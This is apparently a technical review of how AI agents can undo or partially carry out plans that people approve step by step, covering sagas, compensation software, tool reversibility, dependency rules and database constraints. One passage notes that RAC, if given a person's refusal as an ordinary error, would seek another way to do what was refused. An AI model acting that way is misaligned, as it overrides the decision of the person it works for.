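The agent systems closest to this design handle failures as sagas do. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) describe a system in which several language models work out a plan and the user approves it. The system then makes the bookings as a saga, with a cancellation for each one. It keeps a record of every completed action, the reasons for it and what it would take to undo it, and later steps cannot alter this record. Separate checking agents, each seeing only a small part of the record, compare the plan with the user's constraints. When something fails, the system uses its record of which operations depend on which to decide what to cancel.

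The experiments, from March 2025, show why a log is useful. In one, friends must reach a wedding in time for the photographs, and at 1:00 pm an accident near the airport triples driving times there. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leaving for the airport at about 1:00 pm, although Pat had already arrived by 12:40 in the original schedule. A model that loses track of what has already happened can't be relied on to undo it. Claude 3.7 did no better on a Thanksgiving problem similar to the one in *Mnemosyne*. Under its new plan, the oven was left unattended and dinner was half an hour late.

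These results provide little evidence about compensation itself. All the tasks were scheduling puzzles, so no system had to cancel a real booking or get a refund. Chang and Geng explain how their system would handle each disruption but do not report how often it succeeded. The models were also much weaker than current ones, yet GPT-o1 still found a workable schedule for the wedding without help.

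Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the repair out of the model's hands. Their software, RAC, sits between an existing agent and its tools and does the following:

1. It logs every tool call with its inputs and results.
2. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary.
3. If that does not help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
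4. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse and runs a compensating call for each completed action, for example `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`.
5. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's record, so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the cancelled flight still existed.

RAC needs information about which tool undoes which. The developer can list the pairs, or the tool's maker can include the information in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC relies on a language model's guess.

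Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent could pass either by completing a task or by handing it over to a human without leaving side effects. On airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both passed 97%, and the ordinary agent passed 82%. On telecom tasks, RAC passed 99% and SagaLLM passed 100%, but RAC completed 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM completed only 2% and handed over the rest.

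One of their other tasks is much closer to a rejection partway through a plan. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one, and the ordinary agent in none, even when its prompt explained how to recover. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, all of them failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the result is discouraging because the task requires only two cancellations. RAC recorded 15 compensating actions with the weaker model. In a separate test without limits on its effort, SagaLLM got into a loop and made about 34,000 unnecessary ones. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so this may not be due entirely to its design.

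Nobody in these experiments rejected anything. If a developer passed a person's refusal to RAC as an ordinary error, RAC would look for another way to do what the person had just refused. To avoid this, a refusal would have to skip the second and third steps and go directly to the fourth, where RAC undoes everything, including operations unrelated to the rejected one. Perera and colleagues leave more selective undoing to future work.

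More worryingly, when RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original call as having had no side effects. The rule exists because otherwise even printing a line of text would cause an error, as there is no "unprint". But many email tools have no "unsend" either. Unless the language model sent a correction, RAC could cancel B, restore the calendar and leave the attendees believing that the workshop was at B.

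### Effects that outlast their cancellation

Compensation depends on the assumptions that effects can be undone and that the agent can find out how. Four of the eight anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue are ways the first assumption fails after a rejection. Their examples involve cancelled or abandoned tasks, but each has an equivalent in the workshop.

| Anomaly | What happens | In the workshop |
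|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue | Part of an effect survives although the task has been abandoned | The €300 fee |
| Premature externalisation | An effect becomes visible before the task is settled | The email about B goes out before the organiser has decided about A |
| Contaminated speculation | A surviving effect relies on one that was withdrawn | Lunch is on its way to B after the agent has cancelled the room |
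| Phantom compensation | An outsider has already reacted to an effect that was later withdrawn | An attendee has changed a train ticket to get to B |

Premature externalisation is unavoidable here, because accepting step by step is intended to let effects happen early. Trofimov and Novikov therefore count it as a fault only in systems that are meant to hold effects back. The attendee's train ticket is a harder problem. The agent didn't buy it, has no record of it and can't refund it, so the only remedy is to control who sees an effect and when.

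They also set out four limits on what any software can guarantee if it can only call tools and read their replies:

- If a reply gets lost and the tool offers no way to check the outcome, every response is risky. Repeating a payment may pay twice, and refunding it may refund a payment that never went through.
- If two irreversible effects conflict and their order matters, there is no general way to repair the result afterwards.
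- Once an outsider has acted on an effect, withdrawing the effect does not withdraw the reaction.
- Several irreversible effects in different tools can't be made to happen all together or not at all, unless the tools themselves can prepare an action and wait for a signal to complete it.

Trofimov and Novikov derive these limits from their definitions and have not yet proved them formally, but the first and last are versions of well-known results about distributed databases. The first limit matters even if nothing else goes wrong. For example, if the confirmation from B gets lost and the organiser then declines to cancel A, the agent has to undo a booking that may or may not exist.

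### What tools disclose about undoing

Sagas solve the problem of finding the right repair by requiring it to be specified in advance. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the command that ends each transaction also names its compensating transaction and supplies the details it will need. But agents mostly use tools written by other people, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to an agent and calling them. MCP has no standard field for how to undo a call. Its four optional yes-or-no fields about a tool's behaviour indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world.

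Trofimov and Novikov examined how tool makers use the four fields. In July 2026 they contacted 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry, and 4,838 of them returned descriptions of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one field filled in, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had none of the fields filled in.

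The field about destruction is the most relevant to an agent that may have to undo something. Although 65.8% of the tools set it, it means nothing for a tool that only reads data, and only 12.9% set it where it applies. The census covers what the tools declare, not how they behave, and it leaves out servers that run on a user's own machine. A tool's written description may well explain a good cancellation procedure, but an agent would have to work that out separately for each tool, which is the sort of guess RAC leaves to a language model. Perera and colleagues propose a new MCP field that names the compensating tool. This would be an easy improvement, although an agent couldn't learn about a €300 fee from the name alone.

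In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a fuller description that sorts actions into five classes, which they have applied to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The user can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| R2 | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | 18 |
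| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can undo or make up for the effect | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, only 49 (24%) are in the two classes where compensation is straightforward, and more than half are in R4. This looks very bad for the view that an agent can act first and repair later, but the true picture could be better or worse. Each tool is classed by the worst thing it can do, so a general database tool counts as irreversible even though many of its changes are easy to reverse. The labels are also drafts, made with AI help. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible class and only 6 moved to a more reversible one.

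The standard MCP fields cannot express R2, the class for a hotel room that the guest can cancel for a fee, which is the standard example in this literature. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the fields into their classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the registry.

An agent that asks for approval only before actions it can't exactly undo may not ask any less often than one that asks before every change. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a much cruder rule that asked before any action that changed something. The first rule also asks about some outgoing requests that only read data, and about everything in R2. A person who let the agent spend small sums on cancellations would probably see fewer questions. But in these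 recordings, the agent could simply undo hardly any of the changes.

### Undo commands that remove the wrong thing

An undo command can run successfully and still do damage, especially when someone else has been working in the same place. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, made a later edit as a colleague might, and then tried to undo the first. Restoring a saved copy of the file erased the later edit every time. A *three-way merge*, which compares the old version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The successful merges pass the soundness test of Korth and colleagues because the file looks as if only the later edit had been made, while restoring the saved copy fails it.

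Undoing an agent's Git commit can also go wrong. If a colleague has added a commit after the agent's, the usual command for going back one step removes the colleague's commit from the history and keeps the agent's. In another test, the agent made a commit while a merge of two branches was pending. Undoing that commit restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was under way.

In a database, a compensation can be arguably sound and still have a result that people would object to. The agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. The colleague's data is gone, but the database looks as it did at the start, and as it would if the agent had never acted, because the colleague would have had no table to add a row to. Waghmare and Sufi prevented this with a check that blocked the deletion once somebody else had used the table.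 They ran these tests on small examples of their own, so the results don't show how often such losses occur in practice. They do suggest that an agent should check for later changes before it undoes anything.

### Leaving the irreversible operations until last

Defenders of compensation can answer much of this by having the agent leave irreversible operations until the person has decided about everything else. Many plans contain only a few such operations, and Atomix and Cordon already do this with emails. In the workshop example, the agent would book B, order the catering and hire the projector, and only then cancel A, change the calendar and email the attendees. If the organiser decides to keep A, the agent cancels B and the catering, and the attendees receive no email about the change.

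This removes the embarrassing emails but doesn't save the €300. To save that too, the agent needs a way to secure the room without buying it. Trofimov and Novikov recommend that tools offer a price quotation that has no effects, or a temporary hold that expires by itself. If B will hold a room until Friday, the organiser can think it over at no cost. But the venue has to offer this, and some tasks have no equivalent. An agent negotiating a price, for example, has to make an offer to find out how the other side will respond, and the other side may act on that offer.

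In the workshop, waiting until the end for the refund from A temporarily commits the organiser to €15,300 under a limit of €10,500. This breaks no invariant, because the limit applies only to the final bill, but a company credit card might be declined.

The organiser also has to accept or reject the last three operations together, because once the agent has cancelled A, the organiser can no longer safely refuse the change to the calendar or the email. The agent should therefore ask about all three before it carries out any of them, even though the organiser decided on the earlier steps one at a time.

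If the organiser says no at that point, the agent has to cancel B and the catering but can keep the projector, which is just as useful at A. A strict saga would cancel the projector too, because the only relation it records between operations is the order in which they ran.

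## The case for declared dependencies and groups

If the agent states which operations need each other, the organiser can keep or drop the projector without affecting anything else. A *dependency* is a rule that a person may accept one operation only if they also accept another. For example, the organiser may accept the calendar change only if they also accept the booking of B. An *atomic group* is a set of operations that a person must accept or reject together, such as the calendar change and the email. An approval screen with this information can untick the calendar change when the organiser rejects the booking of B, and explain why.

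Declared dependencies and groups give people more choice than whole-plan acceptance. The screen also prevents many incoherent states that a saga would otherwise have to repair, but someone has to list the dependencies correctly.

### Standards for confirming part of a transaction

In the early 2000s OASIS, a technical standards organisation, developed the Business Transaction Protocol for transactions between different companies' software systems. The version from OASIS (2004) opens with a manufacturer that orders parts from a supplier, delivery from a shipper and, for some goods, insurance. One problem it lists is that goods have travelled without the insurance that company policy required.

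Under the protocol, each participant first does its share provisionally, for example by reserving the parts. It then reports that it is *prepared*, meaning it can either confirm or cancel. In an *atom*, either all participants confirm or all cancel. In a *cohesion*, the application chooses which participants confirm (the *confirm-set*), and the rest cancel.

In an OASIS example with three participants, the application asks participants 1 and 3 to prepare. Both succeed, but the application then decides to keep 1 and 2. The coordinator tells 3 to cancel and asks 2 to prepare, and it confirms 1 and 2 only after 2 reports that it is ready. If 2 had cancelled, 1 would have had to cancel too, because a confirm-set behaves like an atom once the application has fixed it.

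The application therefore gets exactly the parts it chose or nothing. But a cohesion by itself doesn't stop the application from choosing badly, for instance by keeping the shipping and cancelling the insurance. OASIS notes that whoever chooses needs detailed knowledge of what each participant is responsible for.

Atoms and cohesions can be nested inside each other, which can rule out bad choices. In the workshop example, operations 1 to 4 could form an atom together with a small cohesion containing only the catering. An outer cohesion would contain this atom and the projector. The organiser could then move to B without ordering lunch, but could not order lunch without moving. This structure allows all six safe subsets and no others, which no division into independent transactions can do.

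Nesting fails when an operation depends on two others that a person can choose separately. Suppose the agent also offers to show a film over lunch, which needs both the catering and the projector. OASIS gives each participant only one superior, so the film can be nested under the catering or the projector, but not both.

A later standard, OASIS's *Web Services Business Activity* (2006), offers a similar choice for work that takes effect immediately and may need compensation later. With an *atomic outcome*, the coordinator must tell all participants to keep their work or all to compensate for it. With a *mixed outcome*, it can decide this separately for each participant, as when a company asks several suppliers for bids and keeps only the cheapest. Every coordinator must support the atomic outcome, but support for the mixed outcome is optional.

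There seems to have been little demand for mixed outcomes. OASIS's *New Issue*, a March 2006 message to the standards committee, complained that nobody had tested whether different companies' implementations of them worked together, and proposed adding tests or removing the feature. In December 2007 len1, in *XTS Mixed_Outcome*, asked on JBoss's developer forum how to keep one participant's work and compensate for that of two others. Mark Little, an editor of the standard, replied that JBoss supported only atomic outcomes because it had found no demand for mixed ones. OASIS nevertheless kept both kinds in version 1.2. The lack of demand is weak evidence about AI agents, since the standard was used by programs dealing with other programs, not by a person choosing from a list of checkboxes.

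### Dependencies as precise rules

The standards let an application choose freely or bind participants into groups, but researchers have defined finer relations. In 1990 Panos Chrysanthis and Krithi Ramamritham introduced ACTA, a formal language for describing how transactions affect one another. Declare, a business process language from Eindhoven University of Technology, has similar rules for the steps of a process. The table shows what some of these rules mean for two operations, *a* and *b*.

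| Rule | Meaning | Effect on partial acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| ACTA: *b* has a commit dependency on *a* | If both commit, *a* commits first | None, as it only fixes the order |
| ACTA: *b* has an abort dependency on *a* | If *a* aborts, *b* aborts | *b* requires *a* |
| ACTA: *b* has an exclusion dependency on *a* | If *a* commits, *b* must abort | The person can't accept both |
| Declare: *a* precedes *b* | *b* can happen only after *a* | *b* requires *a*, and *a* runs first |
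| Declare: *a* and *b* co-exist | If either happens, so does the other | Each requires the other |

In the first row, declaring a commit dependency between the booking of B and the calendar change would ensure that the booking came first, but the organiser could still reject the booking and accept the calendar change. The second rule prevents this.

Declare translates each rule into a logical formula about the whole sequence of steps, so software can check whether a rule is broken permanently or only temporarily. If the agent has changed the calendar but not yet sent the email, the co-existence rule is temporarily broken, and the process cannot end until the agent sends it. This suits plans well, because their invariants also need to hold only at the end.

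### Following the arrows

Each dependency "*b* requires *a*" can be drawn as an arrow from *b* to *a*. A set of operations is *valid* if no arrow leads out of it. Suppose S and T are both valid and there is an arrow from *b* to *a*.

- If *b* is in the union S ∪ T, it is in at least one of the two sets. That set also contains *a*, so the union does too.
- If *b* is in the intersection S ∩ T, it is in both sets. Both also contain *a*, so the intersection does too.

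Unions and intersections of valid sets are therefore valid, so every accepted set X has one largest valid subset, the union of all the valid sets inside it. X also has one smallest valid superset, the intersection of all the valid sets that contain it. At least one valid set always contains X, because the whole plan is valid.

Software can find both sets in time proportional to the number of operations and arrows. To get the largest valid subset, it removes any operation with an arrow to something outside the set, and repeats this until none remain. To get the smallest valid superset, it follows the arrows and adds every operation they lead to. The order of removals or additions doesn't affect the result.

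The workshop plan has these arrows:

- 2 requires 1, because the calendar can name B only if B has a booking.
- 4 requires 1 and 2, because once A is gone, the calendar has to name B and B needs a booking.
- 5 requires 1, because the caterer delivers to B.
- 2 and 3 require each other, because the latest email has to match the calendar.

The arrow from 4 to 1 is redundant, since 4 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 1, but it does no harm. The projector has no arrows.

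Of the 64 subsets, 14 are valid. Seven of these exclude the projector. If the organiser rejects B, operations 2 to 5 must be rejected too, which leaves one valid set. If they accept B but reject the calendar change, the email and the cancellation of A must also be rejected and the catering is optional, so there are two. If they accept B, the calendar change and the email, the cancellation and the catering are both optional, so there are four. The other seven are the same sets with the projector added.

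If the organiser rejects only the booking of B, the largest valid subset of the rest is the projector alone, and the smallest valid superset is the original plan. Both are sensible suggestions for the organiser to choose between.

If the organiser rejects only the email, the calendar change is also removed because it requires the email, and the cancellation of A is removed because it requires the calendar change. The booking of B, the catering and the projector remain, so the caterer delivers lunch to B while the workshop takes place at A. This set is valid and keeps as much as possible of what the organiser accepted, but it is hard to imagine anyone wanting it. An approval screen should therefore show a correction before applying it.

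The arrows also help the agent decide what to ask first. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a method for agents whose users change their instructions along the way. It proves that, among the missing requirements, there is one smallest set from which all the others follow downstream. Suppose the organiser has accepted only the cancellation of A. The booking of B, the calendar change and the email are missing, and the last two depend on the booking. The agent should ask about B first, because the other questions are pointless if the organiser doesn't want B. It may still need to ask more, since someone who wants B might object to the email.

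### Corrections that are not unique

Other kinds of rule lack these properties. If an agent offers two caterers and the organiser may accept only one, each choice is valid alone but their union isn't. If the organiser ticks both, there are two equally large valid subsets and no valid superset. A budget can have the same effect, as with the flight and the hotel that were each affordable but not both. If an operation requires either of two others, there may be more than one smallest valid superset.

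Finding the smallest correction can also become very slow. The *vertex cover* problem is to find the fewest points in a network that touch every line. It is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Any network can be turned into a plan in which each point is an operation and each line means that two operations exclude each other. If a person accepts the whole plan, software must correct it by dropping at least one operation from each such pair, so the smallest set it can drop is a smallest vertex cover. A fast way to find the smallest correction would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

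A budget alone is easier if every operation has a positive price and counts the same. Software can simply drop the most expensive ones until the rest are affordable. But a budget combined with arrows is NP-hard again, because it can encode the *clique* problem, which asks whether a group contains *k* people who all know each other. The encoding works as follows:

1. Make an operation that costs €1 for each person.
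2. Make a free operation for each pair of people who know each other, and let it require both of their operations.
3. Set the spending limit at €*k*, and suppose that someone has accepted everything.

A valid correction keeps at most *k* people, and so at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. It can reach both limits only if there are *k* people who all know each other, so finding the smallest correction also determines whether a clique of size *k* exists.

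This rarely matters for speed, since a computer can check all the million or so subsets of a twenty-operation plan. The loss of uniqueness matters more, because software can work out what a person's choice entails when there are only arrows, but often has to ask the person when there are also exclusions.

### Systems that follow dependencies

ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system from the University of Pennsylvania, was designed for groups such as biologists, who maintain separate databases and want to import each other's changes without agreeing on everything. If one transaction changes a record that an earlier one inserted, the earlier one is its *antecedent*, and a site accepts a transaction only with its antecedents. When two equally trusted transactions conflict, the site puts both on hold, along with anything that builds on them, until a person chooses between them.

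Darcs, a version-control system for code, lets a programmer take individual changes, called patches, from a colleague. It finds some dependencies itself, because two patches that alter the same text can't be reordered. It doesn't detect when one patch calls a function that another defines in a different file. Whoever writes a patch can therefore name the earlier patches it depends on, and Darcs then fetches those patches along with it.

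Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks from a written configuration, infers most dependencies from references in that configuration, and users can declare the rest. The `-target` option limits a run to the resources a user chooses and everything they depend on, which is the smallest valid superset of the user's selection. HashiCorp recommends this option only for exceptional circumstances, such as recovering from a mistake. It warns that routine use can lead to undetected differences between the infrastructure and the configuration.

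The warning illustrates a weakness of one-way arrows. A server requires its network, so targeting the server includes the network too, but targeting the network may produce a new network without the matching changes to its servers. The workshop arrows have the same weakness. They ensure that the organiser cancels A only after securing B, but the organiser can still book B without cancelling A.

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) applies similar rules to what agents produce. It describes an agent system whose research package contradicted itself. The underlying scores and the certificate both showed 60 points and a fail, but the report showed a 100-point "Gold Path". Every file had passed its own checks. Liu proposes declaring how the files depend on each other. If one file fails, everything derived from it is also withheld unless somebody removes the dependency and rechecks the rest.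 In this case the report would be withheld, but the scores and certificate could still be released. Liu has not yet tested whether the complete proposal works better than existing checks.

*A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) applies dependencies to agents that design buildings. An agent submits a change proposal that names the parts it may touch. If someone else has changed the design in the meantime, the system works out what each change affects, directly or through dependencies. It combines the changes if their effects don't overlap, and otherwise commits nothing. In one exercise, a proposal changed only a door, but the comparison listed four other affected parts. A person who saw only "change the door" on an approval screen would not know about those four parts.

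### A test of four acceptance rules

In the most relevant experiment, from *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the facts behind an agent's notes about linked projects, had language models propose updates, and compared four rules for deciding which updates to accept. Software applied the rules using a complete list of dependencies.

An example with two notes shows why the choice of rule matters. The first note should contain 0, and the second should contain 1 minus the first. Both currently contain 1, so only the first is wrong. The model changes only the second, setting it to 0 to be consistent with the wrong value in the first. A check on the second note alone now passes, but accepting the update makes both notes wrong.

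The table shows results for DeepSeek Flash. The first column of figures comes from replaying 130 earlier proposals under each rule, and the other two come from a separate live test.

| Rule | Proposals that made a correct note wrong | Fully correct final states, out of 12 | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 13 | 8 | 0.048 |
| Accept everything or nothing | 0 | 8 | 0.190 |
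| Check each update against the notes accepted so far | 5 | 10 | 0.024 |
| Accept an update only if it and everything it depends on pass | 0 | 10 | 0.024 |

All-or-nothing acceptance did no damage, but it blocked a lot of good work. In the replay it improved the notes in 48 cases, while the dependency rule in the last row improved them in 67. This is the best evidence that people can safely accept part of a plan if they respect its dependencies. The evidence is modest, because the live test had only 12 runs per rule and the dependency rule's advantage over accepting everything could be due to chance.

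The dependency rule could only make results worse for the other model, GLM Flash, because that model made no harmful proposals to block. In the replay, the rule blocked some correct updates because notes they depended on were still wrong, and the average error rose from 0.013 to 0.018.

### Missing dependencies

If the agent leaves out a dependency, the approval screen lets the organiser make an inconsistent choice without warning. For example, if it omits the calendar change's dependency on the email, the number of sets that the arrows allow rises from 14 to 22. All eight additional sets leave the calendar naming B while the latest email names A.

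Language models find most dependencies, but not reliably all of them. In a related experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model had to list the dependencies itself. Over three runs on six sets of projects, it found 414 of 426. It missed the same four in every run, all in one set of projects, so comparing its lists across runs would not have revealed the gap. Because of these omissions, the models were not allowed to edit two outdated notes at first. GLM Flash corrected the notes after a separate check reported the errors, but DeepSeek Flash still ended with mistakes in that set every time.

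*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) derives dependencies from the descriptions of an agent's tools. If a weather tool needs a latitude and a city search provides one, the forecast depends on the search. On benchmarks of tool use, this outperformed letting a language model write the plan by up to 16.8 percentage points. But the method finds only what an operation needs to run. All six operations in the workshop can run without the others, so it would find none of the arrows. The application's developer has to supply any rules that tool descriptions don't express, such as that sending a text message needs mobile service.

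Some designers try to limit the damage by having the system stop when a dependency is unknown. Kuklev's system commits nothing if its dependency analysis is incomplete. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for the written instructions that agents follow. For example, if a payment service starts to count in a different unit, the instructions for calling it, the conversion of amounts and the worked examples all have to change. The updater follows declared dependencies to find everything it should check, and it keeps the old version if any check fails or is inconclusive. These safeguards help only when the software can tell that something is unknown, so they don't cover a dependency that nobody thought to declare. Liu likewise limits the guarantee in his proposal to relations that somebody has written down.

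### False dependencies

A false dependency forces people to accept something they don't need. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that B has no projector and declares that booking B requires hiring one. The number of valid sets falls from 14 to 8, and an organiser who wants B has to pay €800 for an unnecessary projector. The organiser can still see the dependency and object, especially if the screen shows the reason for each one. With enough false dependencies, though, people can again only accept or reject the whole plan.

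Research on *history slicing* shows how quickly dependencies add up. A programmer who wants to copy one change into an older version of a program also needs whatever that change depends on. *The Impact of Systematic Edits in History Slicing* (Funaki, Hayashi and Saeki, 2019) traces three kinds of dependency between edits to files. Two edits are linked if they touch overlapping lines, if the program can't be built with one but not the other, or if they belong to the same Git commit. The slicing tool follows these links until it finds nothing more to add.

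The third kind of link is often false. In one Java project, a single Git commit added the word `final` to declarations in 82 files. The additions didn't depend on each other, but anyone who needed one of them had to take them all, along with 14 other Git commits whose changes the additions had overwritten. Funaki and colleagues looked for Git commits that made the same sort of edit in many places and removed the links between those edits. In three project histories, this cut the average size of the result by 13.3%, 20.7% and 57.2%.

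Removing links can separate edits that depend on each other. One of the researchers checked 109 of these repetitive Git commits by hand and found dependent edits in 7, although in two of those, other links still kept the necessary edits together. An agent can avoid this mistake by putting all its edits into one atomic group, but then the programmer can only accept or reject them all.

The list of arrows for the workshop is incomplete. It allows the organiser to reject only the cancellation of A, which would bring spending to €15,300, and 8 of its 14 valid sets break the spending limit. Adding an arrow from 1 to 4 would fix this, because the first four operations would then form an atomic group and the arrows would allow exactly the six safe subsets. Rejecting the email would then leave only the projector, instead of a lunch at the wrong venue.

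But this extra arrow is right only for these prices and this limit. If the limit were €11,500, the organiser could afford to book B and keep A, for €11,000, or to hire the projector and stay at A, but not to do both, which would cost €11,800. The union of two safe sets would then be unsafe, so no list of arrows could describe the safe subsets exactly.

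## The case for conditions on the resulting state

A spending limit is awkward to express as dependencies between operations, but easy to write as a condition on the final bill. The other three invariants in the workshop are also conditions on the final state. Software can therefore apply the accepted operations to a copy of the data, test the invariants there, and allow any set that passes.

People can reuse these conditions across tasks. An agent writes a new plan with new dependencies for every task, but the same spending limit applies to all of them. The conditions also test the state itself rather than which operations the organiser ticked. Suppose a colleague has already booked B by phone. The arrows would still require the organiser to accept operation 1 before changing the calendar, which would book the room twice. But changing the calendar to B would meet the condition that the venue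 in the calendar has a booking, so the organiser can reject operation 1.

### State and transition constraints

Database researchers call such conditions *integrity constraints*. Hammer and McLeod (1975), in *Semantic Integrity in a Relational Data Base System*, distinguish constraints on a single state of the data from constraints on how the data may change. All four workshop invariants are state constraints. A rule that a salary may never go down is a transition constraint, because testing it requires both the old salary and the new one.

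Partial acceptance sometimes needs transition constraints too. When the agent in the earlier example undid the move to B, all four invariants held at the end, but the organiser had lost €300. The spending limit couldn't prevent this, since the final bill was well below it. A rule that the total paid in cancellation fees must not rise would have prevented the loss.

Transition constraints also help when the starting state already breaks a rule. Suppose the company cuts the limit to €4,000 while the organiser is reading the plan. A alone costs €5,000, so no subset passes, not even the empty one. A more useful rule would require spending either to be within the limit or not to increase.

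Eswaran and Chamberlin (1975), in *Functional Specifications of Subsystem for Database Integrity*, also distinguish immediate from delayed checking and let users specify what the database should do when a condition fails. The timing of checks matters most here because even a good plan passes through bad states.

### Checking at the end of a transaction

SQL, the standard database language, calls delayed checking *deferred*. Suppose one database holds both the calendar and a record of the latest email. The following code declares that the two must name the same venue, and then changes both:

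```sql
CREATE ASSERTION email_matches_calendar CHECK (
  NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 'a mismatch'
    FROM calendar c, latest_email e
    WHERE c.event_id = e.event_id
      AND c.venue <> e.venue))
DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED;

UPDATE calendar     SET venue = 'B' WHERE event_id = 1;
UPDATE latest_email SET venue = 'B' WHERE event_id = 1;
COMMIT;
```

After the first update, the calendar has B and the email still has A. With immediate checking, the database would refuse that update, and as with the bank transfer, reversing the order wouldn't help. With deferred checking, the database checks only at `COMMIT`, when the two match again. If the organiser has rejected the second update, they still differ at `COMMIT`, so the database returns an error and rolls back the first update.

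The Oracle database manual page *CREATE ASSERTION* gives an example in which immediate checking would make an ordinary task impossible. One rule requires every department to have an employee, and another requires every employee to belong to an existing department. Nobody could then create a new department, because neither the department nor its first employee could be added first. Deferred checking lets a user add both in one transaction. Oracle checks after every statement by default, so a developer who forgot the `DEFERRABLE` line above would block the full plan as well as its unsafe parts.

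### Why assertions were rare

An *assertion* is a constraint that can cover several tables. Koppelaars (2016), in *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row constraints*, noted that assertions had been in the SQL standard since 1992, while Oracle was still considering them. *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions* lists what SQL databases offered instead: conditions on a single row, uniqueness within a table, and references from one row to another.

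PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, still has no assertions. Wildish (2018) submitted a prototype in *Implementing SQL ASSERTION*, and the project returned it with feedback in January 2019. When Magueta proposed the feature again in *CREATE ASSERTION* in February 2026, Tom Lane, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, replied that everyone who had looked at it had "run away screaming". Lane cited slow performance, complexity, and the risk of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever. Permissions are another problem, because the standard seems to let anyone who can read a table block other people's changes to it by declaring an assertion that those changes would break.

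Some of these problems have solutions. In Magueta's discussion, Wildish explained how a database can avoid rechecking everything after each change. For example, adding a booking can't break the rule that every venue in the calendar has a booking, so the database needs to recheck the affected venues only when someone edits the calendar, or changes or deletes a booking. Wildish (2026) also reported that Oracle had added a new kind of permission for assertions.

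Simultaneous changes are harder to check. Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call, and the only two on call sign off at the same moment in separate transactions. Each transaction's check may pass because the other doctor is still listed as on call, leaving nobody on call. Preventing this usually requires locks or a stricter, less widely used way of running transactions. The same problem could occur if two people accepted parts of two agents' plans at once.

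Oracle's database has supported assertions since release 23.26.1, but according to its manual, they can't use totals or other aggregates or refer to data in another database. Three of the four workshop invariants could be Oracle assertions if one database held all the data, but a limit on total spending could not.

Much of the difficulty in this history comes from having to check every change to a busy database quickly. Approval screens face less of it because they have to check only when a person makes a choice, and they can do so with ordinary queries, including one that adds up the costs.

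### Checking an accepted set

The whole procedure is short:

1. Make a copy of the current state.
2. Apply the accepted operations to it, in the order in which they stood in the plan. If one of them can't run, report it and stop.
3. Test every invariant on the result.
4. If any invariant fails, report it along with the operations that affect it, including the rejected ones.
5. If they all hold, carry out the operations for real.

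For code, the copy would be a separate branch, and automated tests would serve as imperfect invariants. In the workshop, the check allows exactly the 6 safe subsets out of 64, whereas the first list of arrows allowed 14. If the limit rises to €11,500, no list of arrows can describe the safe subsets exactly, but changing one number in the check makes it allow the eight that are then safe.

In the fourth step, software can find the relevant operations by recording which data each operation changes and which data each invariant depends on. If the organiser rejects only the cancellation of A, the error message should give the amount over the limit, the cost of each accepted operation and the €5,000 that cancelling A would have saved. These details are much more useful than the name of the failed invariant alone.

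The accepted operations should count as one update, with invariants tested on the state that results from all of them. *Transactional memory with data invariants*, by Harris and Peyton Jones, describes an extension of the programming language Haskell that tests a condition declared by the programmer with every atomic update, and so can identify the first update to break it. Testing after each operation in a plan could similarly identify the first one to break an invariant, but this works when every operation should leave the invariant true. In the workshop plan, such a test of the spending limit would always flag the booking of B, which takes spending to €11,000 even when the organiser accepts the full plan.

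### When the person has to choose

The check shows that an accepted set is unsafe, but not how to repair it. If the organiser has rejected only the cancellation of A, there are two natural repairs.

| Repair | What takes effect | Final spending |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the cancellation of A | All six operations | €10,300 |
| Drop the booking of B, the calendar change, the email and the catering | The projector alone | €5,800 |

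A program that looked for the smallest correction would choose the first repair, because it changes one decision instead of four. But that repair overrides the organiser's only objection, and cancelling A may be irreversible. The second repair respects the objection but discards almost everything the organiser agreed to. Only the organiser knows whether A or B matters more, so the system should ask. The organiser may also have another solution, such as permission to exceed the limit.

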